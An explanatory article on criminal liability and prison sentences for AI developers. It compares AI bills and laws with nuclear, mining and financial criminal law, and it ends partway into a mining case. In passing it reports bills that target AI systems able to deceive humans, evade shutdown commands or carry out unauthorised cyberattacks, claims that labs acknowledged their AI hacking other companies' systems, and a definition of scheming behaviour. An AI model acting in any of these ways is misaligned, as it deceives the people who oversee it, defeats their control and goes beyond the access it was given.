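# Criminal liability and prison sentences for AI developers, compared with nuclear, aviation and financial law

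## How the law punishes companies and the people who run them

Criminal liability for AI developers means that companies that train AI models, and the people who run or work for them, can be prosecuted for breaking rules on AI safety. A frontier developer is one that trains the most capable models, as each law defines them. Courts can fine convicted companies and imprison convicted people, and bills introduced in 2026 would allow prison sentences for some breaches by AI developers. Supporters of such laws expect the threat of prison to worry executives who treat fines as a cost of business. Critics expect the offences to be vague, people to be made scapegoats, and engineers to stop reporting problems. Much of the useful evidence comes from nuclear power, mining, aviation and finance, which have had criminal penalties for decades, and most of it is from the United States and Britain.

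### Civil penalties, orders and crimes

A regulator that catches a company breaking a rule usually has several ways to respond. American environmental law shows the choice clearly, because many of its statutes contain both civil and criminal provisions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces them, and EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement* describes three routes:

- **Administrative action.** The agency acts on its own authority, without going to court. It sends a notice of violation, or it orders the company to comply, with or without a money penalty.
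- **A civil lawsuit.** The Department of Justice sues on the agency's behalf. The court can impose a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction, and can order specific corrections, such as installing pollution-control equipment.
- **Prosecution.** The government usually keeps this for wilful or knowing violations. A conviction can bring a fine, restitution (repaying the cost of the harm) and, for an individual, prison.

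Suppose a law required every AI developer to run a particular safety test on a new model before releasing it, and an engineer at one company skipped the test and released the model. A regulator with powers like the EPA's could order the company to withdraw the model until it had run the test, and a civil court could add a penalty. The EPA sets its civil penalties to recover what the violator gained by not complying and to reflect how serious the violation was. An AI developer might gain a few weeks' lead over a competitor, which is much harder to value in dollars than a filter that a factory failed to install.

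Civil and criminal cases also differ in how much the government has to prove. In a civil case it needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that its account is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. English courts use the same two standards but call the civil one the "balance of probabilities". A company can settle a civil case with the EPA without admitting that it broke the law, but pleading guilty to a criminal charge establishes that it did.

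The other big difference between civil and criminal liability is state of mind. Civil liability under US environmental law is strict, so a company is liable for a violation regardless of what it knew about the rule. If our engineer had skipped the test by honest mistake, the company would still owe the penalty. Most of the environmental crimes that the EPA investigates, by contrast, require that the violator knew the relevant facts. Not every civil regime is strict, but where one is, the regulator can win without proving what anyone knew or intended.

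Civil enforcement may also be limited. *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes a recent US Supreme Court ruling that administrative hearings may violate the constitutional right to a jury trial. It is still unsettled how the ruling affects the EPA, but the ruling suggests that a new AI regulator could not safely assume it could fine companies through its own hearings.

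### The act, the harm and the cause

Nearly every crime requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, occurring together. Saylor Academy's *The Elements of a Crime*, an introductory law text, adds that some crimes also require a bad result, so the prosecution must prove the harm and its cause. The "act" can be an omission, such as failing to run a test. Because the guilty state of mind must coincide with the act, it matters when people learn of a failure. An engineer who honestly believed that a colleague had run the test, and learned the truth a week after release, had no guilty knowledge at release. Whether it was a crime to leave the model online after that would be a separate question.

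Lawyers separate conduct offences from result offences. A conduct offence, such as releasing a model without a required test, is complete once someone does the forbidden thing, even if no harm follows. A result offence, such as causing a death by releasing an untested model, requires a specified harm that the accused caused. The death case would be far harder to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody died, that the model contributed to the death, and that the test would have exposed the fault in time for somebody to act on it. If a user had deliberately misused the model, the defence would argue that the user, not the engineer, caused the death.

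Conduct offences are attractive for rules meant to prevent disasters because prosecutors need not wait for the disaster. Their wording matters a great deal, since under the rule of lenity US courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Our engineer would have little room to argue if the law named the test, but a law that demanded "adequate testing" would invite a long dispute about whether the company's tests were adequate, and the defendant would get the benefit of any real ambiguity.

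### The ladder of mental states

*Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) ranks four such states. Its definitions come from the Model Penal Code, an influential template that the American Law Institute wrote for legislators. The table applies the four states to the engineer and adds strict liability and wilfulness, a word common in American statutes.

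| State of mind | What prosecutors would have to show about the engineer |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | The engineer released the model without the test. Nothing more. |
| Negligence | The engineer did not see that the untested model could cause harm, but a reasonable person taking ordinary care would have. |
| Recklessness | The engineer was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm and released the model anyway, say to meet a launch date. |
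| Knowledge | The engineer was practically certain that the model would cause harm, though harm was not the goal. |
| Wilfulness | The engineer knew that skipping the test was against the law and did it regardless. |
| Purpose | The engineer skipped the test so that the model would cause harm. |

Real statutes are messier than this. Berris and Foster (2024), in *Components of Federal Criminal Law*, point out that US federal law has no standard framework of mental states, so courts work out what each offence requires from context and earlier cases. Wilfulness is hard to rank because courts often take it to mean awareness that the conduct is unlawful, which depends on what the engineer knows about the law rather than what harm they expect. An engineer could therefore wilfully skip the test while sincerely believing the model is safe.

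Strict liability is also awkward because American law allows it only for a limited class of crimes, generally involving things like explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone who handles them should expect regulation. A legislature that allowed convictions for untested models without proof of a guilty mind would in effect be treating those models like explosives and toxic substances.

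Much also depends on which part of the offence the mental state applies to. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, lists this among three questions that regularly arise about federal crimes, along with whether the statute requires a mental state at all and what its words mean. In the EPA's usage, a "knowing" violation requires only that the person was aware of the facts that made up the violation. Our engineer knew that nobody had run the test, so that case is fairly easy. If "knowingly" applies to the harm instead, prosecutors must show that the engineer was practically certain of disaster. Hardly anyone who releases a commercial product is, so the offence would be nearly useless.

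### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind of its own, so courts need a rule for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. American and English courts chose very different rules.

The US rule that makes companies criminally liable for their employees' offences is broad. Dervan (2011) traces it to *New York Central*, a 1909 Supreme Court decision that brought *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a doctrine from civil injury cases, into criminal law. Under the Department of Justice's guidance to its prosecutors, *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and intended, at least partly, to benefit the company. In *Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that the guilty employee had only been serving his own ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction,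 reasoning that his advancement depended on the company doing well and avoiding trouble with its regulator. The Congressional Research Service (2013) notes that a company is liable even if it expressly told the employee not to commit the offence.

An engineer who skipped the test to meet a launch date would therefore make an American company guilty, even if its safety handbook required the test, but one who skipped it purely to sabotage the company for a competitor would not. Dervan thinks the standard is far too low, because a company can be convicted for the crimes of a single low-level rogue employee. That is a fair description of the law on paper, but in practice the department tells prosecutors to weigh factors including how widespread the wrongdoing was, how good the company's compliance programme was, and whether a civil remedy would be enough. So much of a careful company's protection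 depends on the prosecutor's judgement.

English law started with a narrower rule for crimes that require a guilty mind. Prosecutors had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", a test that the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* takes from *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972). In a 2018 case against Barclays, the High Court stressed that this person must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter concerned. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only board members could meet this test in practice, and even then it was difficult to prove. Our engineer would not have met it. For strict liability offences, though, English courts could already hold a company responsible for an ordinary employee's actions.

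Parliament first worked around the problem by creating offences of failing to prevent bribery, from 2010, then the facilitation of tax evasion, then fraud. These make a company liable for employees and others who act for it, but it has a defence if it had adequate or reasonable procedures. None of them covers AI safety. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 then changed the basic test for a list of economic crimes. If the crime was committed on or after 26 December 2023, the company is guilty if a "senior manager" committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extended that test to every criminal offence. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) presents the change as a way to fit the law to modern corporations, particularly large and complex ones.

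A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The engineer would still probably not be a senior manager, but the person in charge of model releases at an AI developer might well be one. If that person ordered the engineer to skip the test, and doing so was a crime, the company would be guilty too.

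The English rule is now harsher than the American one in one respect, because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) gives the example of a manager who diverts company money into a personal account, which could make the company liable for a fraud against itself. Good compliance procedures are no defence, though they may persuade prosecutors not to charge. Osborne Clarke and Slaughter and May, which call the change far-reaching, are law firms that advise companies on this risk, so they may be overstating its importance. By July 2026 prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the test, and nobody knows how courts will interpret "substantial part" or "apparent authority".

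### Why prison is a separate question

A company cannot be imprisoned, so it can be liable only for offences that carry a fine, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance. Slaughter and May expects that prosecutors will not charge companies with offences for which imprisonment is the only possible sentence. A law that imposes prison sentences on AI developers therefore has to identify the individuals who can be held liable.

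Attribution rules turn an employee's crime into the company's crime, but they do not make the chief executive guilty of what an engineer did. Legislatures or courts have to create separate rules to make officers liable, for instance where they consented to the company's offence or neglected to stop it.

Department of Justice policy is to pursue provable charges against individuals, especially senior ones, even when the company offers to plead guilty. The department reasons that a company acts only through people, so punishing them "may provide the strongest deterrent". That is a prosecutor's judgement, not a research finding. It also leaves open which people to punish. An engineer who skipped a test is the easiest to convict, since the logs would record who released the model. The manager who set an impossible launch date may deserve more of the blame but be much harder to convict.

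Anyone drafting a criminal regime for AI developers has to answer four questions:

1. What is forbidden: a named test that an inspector can check, or something as open as unsafe development?
2. Who answers for it: the engineer, the manager, the chief executive, the company, or several of them together?
3. What must the prosecution prove about the accused's state of mind, and must it also prove that the breach caused harm?
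4. What does the threat change in the way people at these companies behave, including what they are willing to write down and report?

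## What AI laws and bills punish, and how

The main AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union fine companies and do not imprison anyone. Prison sentences appear mostly in bills, of which the most far-reaching is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026. These laws and bills punish four types of conduct:

- **Causing harm.** Someone dies, say, because our engineer released an untested model.
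- **Breaking a rule.** The engineer skips a test that the law requires, whether or not anyone gets hurt.
- **Acting without a licence.** The company trains or releases a model without the government's permission, even if it does so carefully.
- **Filing something false.** The company tells a regulator that the engineer ran the test.

### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For each violation, the company can be made to pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

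SB 53 doesn't list required tests, so whether our engineer's company broke the law would depend on what it had promised in its framework. It could owe up to $1 million if it had committed to the skipped test, but skipping a test that wasn't in the framework would probably not be a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a tougher version, which set maximums of $10 million and $30 million and prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower penalties and the removal of that prohibition as a condition of signing.

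The EU AI Act has much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, for example by giving the Commission incorrect information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned practices, such as some kinds of manipulation, the maximum is 7% of turnover or €35 million.

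None of these three laws creates a crime, so a developer's staff cannot go to prison under any of them. In Britain, however, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Act also widened corporate liability. Someone can therefore be imprisoned for building a model, but hardly any company would openly defend this kind of tool, so the offence is little guide to how a legislature would treat an ordinary commercial model that turned out to be dangerous.

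### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, introduced the Senate bill (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI, and then require companies to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

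The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence, defined as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists funding one, which could expose investors as well as developers.

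The ban also covers systems short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it applies to any system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

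The ban on precursor characteristics may matter more than the ban on superintelligence itself. When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office pointed out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. If the capacity for unauthorised cyberattacks is a precursor characteristic, then by the sponsors' own account some existing models may already have one. Tom's Guide is probably right that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but it could still prohibit some of them.

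**The pause** would start immediately and apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The head of the new department would adjust this number every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training, usually to adapt it to a particular task. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, which could take years.

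The pause would immediately make a frontier developer's everyday work illegal. It would also be much easier to enforce than the ban, because prosecutors would need records of a training run and an estimate of its size, but would not have to prove that the system was smarter than people. Read literally, it would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a newly discovered safety flaw. A sensible version of the bill would include an exception for that.

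Stan reports that after the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

### Who would go to prison under it

The bill treats people differently depending on their role:

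| Who | What they could face |
|---|---|
| Company decisionmakers who recklessly break certain provisions | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| Individuals unaffiliated with a company who do the same | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| Employees who are not decisionmakers | A ban of 10 years from the AI industry |
| Companies | Loss of authorisation to operate, forced dissolution, and forfeiture of assets and intellectual property connected with the violation |

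Suppose our engineer fine-tunes a covered model during the pause because the head of model releases asked for it. The head of releases would presumably be a decisionmaker and could go to prison, while the engineer would more likely be barred from the industry. That fits the common intuition that the boss is more to blame. Harder cases include a research lead who chooses which training runs to start, or a safety officer who could have vetoed the run but stayed quiet.

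The treatment of unaffiliated individuals is stranger. Training a model from scratch with 10²⁵ operations costs far more than almost any individual could afford, but fine-tuning a published one can be cheap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A hobbyist who fine-tuned it during the pause could in principle face 20 years in prison, while an engineer who did the same on a company's orders would face an industry ban. I doubt the sponsors intended that difference.

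Requiring recklessness gives the accused some protection, because they must have been aware of the risk. A manager who honestly miscounted the operations used in training would be careless at most, while one who saw an estimate just over the threshold and told the team to continue would be far more likely to be found reckless. Tom's Guide describes the offenders as people who "recklessly violate the law", which suggests that the recklessness concerns the violation itself. If so, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone was harmed or that the accused expected harm.

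### How the bill changed in September

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September, almost three weeks before they introduced the bill. The summary differs from the introduced version in ways relevant to prosecution.

The early definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced version is much narrower because it requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. One could argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks and so would have met the early definition. Even the new wording may still not be clear enough for a criminal court.

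The penalties also became narrower. The summary described sentences of up to 20 years for any person who attempted to violate or circumvent the bill's pauses and prohibitions. It did not mention recklessness or distinguish between a chief executive and a junior employee. The press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, updated the definition of superintelligence but kept the old description of the penalties. It therefore gives the impression that far more people risk prison than the bill provides for.

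Both documents compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Could it pass?

Both versions were still in committee in early November. When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda on "day 1".

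The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Licensing is central to the bill, but Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. I think the bill is very unlikely to become law before 2029.

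Even people who share the sponsors' worries disagree about the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Other bills

The harshest sentence in any of these proposals is in SB 1493, a Tennessee Senate bill filed in December 2025. The bill would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide, to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, or to develop an emotional relationship with a user. Class A felonies in Tennessee, which include second-degree murder, carry 15 to 60 years in prison. Under the bill as introduced, an engineer who trained a companion chatbot could therefore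 receive a harsher sentence than an executive who built superintelligence would under the Sanders-Casar bill.

The Tennessee offence also differs in who can be charged. It applies to whoever does the training, so our engineer would be an obvious defendant. Prosecutors would not need to show that the chatbot had hurt anybody.

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill to protect children from chatbots, is much milder. The version introduced in October 2025 would make it a crime to provide a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it risks drawing minors into sexual conduct or encouraging suicide. The maximum penalty would be a fine of $100,000 per offence, with no prison sentence.

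Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and bar them from deploying a system unless they complied. The programme would look for dangers such as "scheming behavior", which the text on congress.wiki defines as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill has no prison sentence for the developer's staff.

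Hawley had already tried to use criminal law against AI development, but for national security reasons. In January 2025, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (Hawley, 2025) proposed amending the federal criminal code to stop Americans from advancing AI capabilities within China. The bill is about where people do the work and who benefits, so a safe model could still be illegal.

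Congress also has a model closer to California's SB 53. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft from June 2026, which means it was circulated for comment before being formally introduced as a bill. Its first title covers frontier AI governance. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists defined terms that also appear in SB 53, including "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident". The draft adds a term for independent verification organisations.

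### The four types compared

This table sorts the main laws and bills by what they punish. For the bills, it gives the penalties in the introduced versions.

| Law or bill | Type of conduct | Who answers | Maximum penalty | Prison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Rule broken; false statement | Company | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Rule broken; false statement | Company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
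| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Rule broken; false information | Company | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, abuse-image tools (passed) | Rule broken | Anyone who makes or supplies the tool | 5 years | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Rule broken; licence lacked | Decisionmakers, unaffiliated individuals, company | 20 years; forced closure | Yes |
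| Tennessee SB 1493 (bill) | Rule broken | Whoever trains the system | 60 years | Yes |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Rule broken | Whoever provides the chatbot | $100,000 per offence | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal S. 2938 (bill) | Rule broken; licence lacked | Developer | At least $1 million a day, with no stated cap | No |

These laws and bills all mainly punish conduct, and none requires a model to have killed someone. If a model contributes to a death, prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law, such as manslaughter.

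The prison sentences in the table are all for building or providing something, not for lying about it. An early version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that Senator Scott Wiener wrote before SB 53, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in the state. Critics warned that start-up founders could go to jail over honest mistakes, although perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August 2024, leaving civil penalties, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month.

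General criminal law may fill some of that gap. New York already makes it a felony, punishable by up to four years in prison, to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information and intending to defraud the state. An executive who knowingly filed a false report under the RAISE Act might therefore risk prison even though the Act has no criminal penalties. Prosecutors would still have to prove the intent to defraud, and they would have no case against an executive who believed what the engineer said about the test.

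## Prison for breaking a licence or a safety rule: nuclear and mining law

Since 1954, American nuclear law has made it a crime to work without a licence or to break a safety rule. Both are conduct offences, so prosecutors do not have to prove harm. Mining law contains a similar crime. These offences are the closest precedents for a law that would imprison our engineer for skipping a required test, even if the model turned out to be safe.

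### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

The Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bans anyone from making, owning, using, importing or exporting a "utilization or production facility" without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC is the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. In practice, the ban covers reactors and the plants that produce or separate material such as plutonium. A parallel ban in the Code covers the material itself, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

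Under the U.S. Code, wilfully breaking either ban carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The ban on facilities also requires people to act "in accordance with" their licence. Read literally, this means a licensed company that ignored its conditions could face the same charge as a company that never applied for a licence.

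Most other breaches fall under a catch-all crime. Anyone who wilfully breaks another provision of the Act, or a regulation that the NRC issued under its main rule-making powers, faces up to two years in prison, or up to 20 with the same hostile intent. The same penalties apply to attempts and conspiracies. The NRC's regulations also identify which rules carry criminal penalties. In the part on licensing new nuclear plants, eCFR's *Criminal penalties* states that they apply to wilful breaches of every section except those it lists.

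Nuclear law therefore punishes operating without a licence much more severely than breaking a rule under one. Under an AI law with the same structure, an engineer who knowingly skipped a required test at a licensed developer would risk up to two years in prison, while the founder of a company that secretly trained an unlicensed model would risk up to ten. Prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness in both cases.

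The Act sets maximum fines of $5,000 for the catch-all crime and $10,000 for unlicensed activity. These amounts are low because Congress set them decades ago. A later general statute raises the maximum to $250,000 for individuals convicted of most federal felonies.

In 1980, the year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, Congress added a separate crime for people who build reactors or supply their parts. As the U.S. Code sets it out, prosecutors must prove that:

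1. the accused was a director, officer or employee of a firm building a licensed facility or supplying its components;
2. the accused "knowingly and willfully" broke a rule or licence condition, or caused somebody else to;
3. the breach significantly impaired a "basic component", or could have done so if nobody had noticed it.

Basic components include whatever keeps the reactor's coolant in, shuts the reactor down safely, or limits a release of radiation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of $25,000 for each day of the violation, or both. Reactor building sites and component factories must prominently display the text of the offence, so an employee would struggle to claim they didn't know about it.

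This offence sits between a pure conduct offence and a result offence. A paperwork slip is not enough, but prosecutors don't have to wait for an accident. A similar offence might work well for AI developers, because they also rely on outside suppliers. Suppose a testing contractor faked the results for the mechanism that shuts a model down. Prosecutors could charge the contractor's staff if the false results could have left the mechanism unreliable, even if nobody needed to use it. They would still need an agreed list of an AI system's "basic components", and no law yet contains one.

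### Is 20 years like the penalty for building a nuclear weapon?

In their one-page summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar described its 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The relevant terms are in Title 42 and in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2022), which covers federal crimes generally:

| Conduct | Prison term |
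|---|---|
| Knowingly taking part in developing or making an atomic weapon | At least 25 years, up to life |
| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without lawful authority | Any number of years, up to life |
| Helping the nuclear weapons programme of a listed terrorist group or state sponsor of terrorism | Up to 20 years |
| Stealing nuclear material, or handling it without authority where death, serious injury or major damage is likely | Up to 20 years, or up to life in some cases where someone dies |
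| Wilfully running a reactor, or holding plutonium or enriched uranium, without a licence | Up to 10 years, or life with hostile intent |
| Passing on restricted nuclear data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States | Up to 10 years, or life with hostile intent |
| Wilfully breaking another nuclear safety rule | Up to 2 years, or up to 20 with hostile intent |

The comparison is wrong for the most obvious offence, unlawfully helping to develop an atomic weapon. That offence carries a minimum sentence of 25 years, which is longer than the bill's maximum. Until 2004, its maximum was ten years, the same as for running an unlicensed reactor.

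The 20-year figure best matches the penalty for helping a terrorist power's weapons programme. "Related to" is loose enough to cover that crime, so the sponsors' claim is defensible as worded. But most readers would wrongly take it to mean that the penalty for building a bomb is 20 years.

Most of what the bill prohibits is better compared to operating an unlicensed reactor. Training a large model during the proposed pause would be an ordinary commercial activity carried out without permission, involving no weapon or foreign enemy. Nuclear law punishes such unlicensed work with up to ten years in prison and requires wilfulness. The bill would allow 20 years for recklessness, which is easier to prove. It would therefore be harsher than nuclear law on unauthorised work, though milder on the forbidden weapon itself.

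### What happens short of prosecution

Most people who break nuclear rules never meet a prosecutor. The NRC sorts violations by seriousness, from severity level IV (the least serious that it normally records) to level I. For operating reactors it often uses colours instead, from green to red. NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 describes the possible responses, which get steadily tougher:

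- For a minor violation, inspectors usually record the problem and the company's plan to fix it, without formally citing the company.
- For something more serious, the NRC issues a notice of violation.
- If the company keeps repeating a violation, fails to find its own problems or acts wilfully, the NRC may add a civil penalty.
- The NRC can also order changes to a licence, suspend it or revoke it, and can ban a person from licensed work.

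The Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute, so criminal cases are separate from the NRC's counts of "escalated" actions, its term for the more serious ones. The figures for 2025 come from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| Notices of violation without a civil penalty | 54 | 56 |
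| Notices of violation with a civil penalty | 14 | 12 |
| Total proposed penalties | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Penalty cases involving wilfulness | 1 | 2 |

The penalties that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in 2025 averaged about $17,000, and none was against a reactor operator. Together they came to less than the maximum for one violation lasting one day, which is $372,240 according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026).

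The NRC welcomes the high share of notices without penalties as a sign that companies are finding and correcting their own mistakes. The high share could also reflect leniency, and some cases support that reading. In 2024 the NRC investigated Mistras Group over wilfully falsified calibration certificates for equipment used to test nuclear plants. After mediation, the company agreed to an order recording its commitments, and the NRC dropped both the citation and any penalty. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a senior technician falsified radiation surveys, and the operator received a notice of violation but no fine.

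The NRC can also act against individuals under its deliberate-misconduct rule, which covers employees of licensed companies as well as contractors and suppliers. The rule forbids intentional acts that a person knows would put the company in breach of an NRC requirement. It also forbids knowingly giving the NRC or the company information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to regulation. Knowingly breaking an employer's own procedure can count if the breach would put the company in violation.

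In July 2025, for example, the NRC issued a notice to a named individual for a level III violation of the rule, according to its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*. In 2024 it issued one order banning a person from licensed work. Bans can be for a fixed period or permanent. A specialist whose skills are worth little outside the industry may fear a ban more than a fine that an employer would pay.

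A regulator could apply the same rule to our engineer without a trial. It would have to show that the engineer knew the test was required and skipped it, but could then issue a warning or a one-year ban rather than seek prison. The Sanders-Casar bill's ten-year ban for ordinary employees is a harsher version of the same idea.

### Davis-Besse: prosecuted for what they told the regulator

The most instructive American nuclear prosecution arose from a near-accident. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of certain reactors about cracks around the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. Operators of the most vulnerable plants had to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait.

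FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a planned refuelling shutdown the following spring. It assured the NRC that earlier inspections of the lid had been thorough, but boric acid deposits from leaking coolant had hidden part of the lid from the inspectors. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The next month, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's coolant.

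Nobody was hurt, so prosecutors had no harm to charge anyone with. In January 2006 a grand jury indicted two former employees and a consultant under the general federal law against false statements and concealment, rather than for breaking a nuclear safety rule:

| Accused | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Engineering manager | Convicted on three counts in 2007; three years' probation, including four months' home confinement, and a $7,500 fine |
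| Andrew Siemaszko | Systems engineer | Convicted on three counts in 2008; three years' probation and a $4,500 fine |
| Rodney Cook | Consultant | Acquitted |

FirstEnergy's nuclear company avoided trial by agreeing to pay $28 million and acknowledging that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No senior executive faced charges. The NRC had separately proposed a $5.45 million civil penalty, its largest ever.

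A charge based on the letters to the NRC was much simpler to prove than one of wilfully running a damaged reactor. Prosecutors could compare the letters with the company's own inspection records and ask who had known that they were misleading. To prove that someone had wilfully run a damaged reactor, they would have had to show that the person knew about the damage, and nobody had seen the hole.

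The case also gives some support to the worry about scapegoats. Siemaszko said he had pushed for the lid to be cleaned, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, took his side. The jury rejected his defence, and an appeals court upheld both convictions in 2010. But the manager and the engineer who had worked on the documents were easier to convict than anyone who had set the plant's priorities, and the same problem would arise with our engineer and the head of model releases.

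Proving what someone knew was difficult even with those documents. The NRC had banned Geisen from the industry for five years, but one of its licensing boards overturned the ban in 2009. The board was not persuaded that he had actually known the statements were false, although the NRC only had to show that this was more likely than not. The judge at his criminal trial had allowed the jury to convict if Geisen had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but the NRC's case for the ban depended on actual knowledge. An AI law would need to settle whether an executive who deliberately avoids seeing test results is as guilty as one who has read them.

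### Upper Big Branch: a chief executive goes to prison

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey Energy owned the mine through a subsidiary. Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, was not at the mine that day, and prosecutors did not charge him with causing the deaths.

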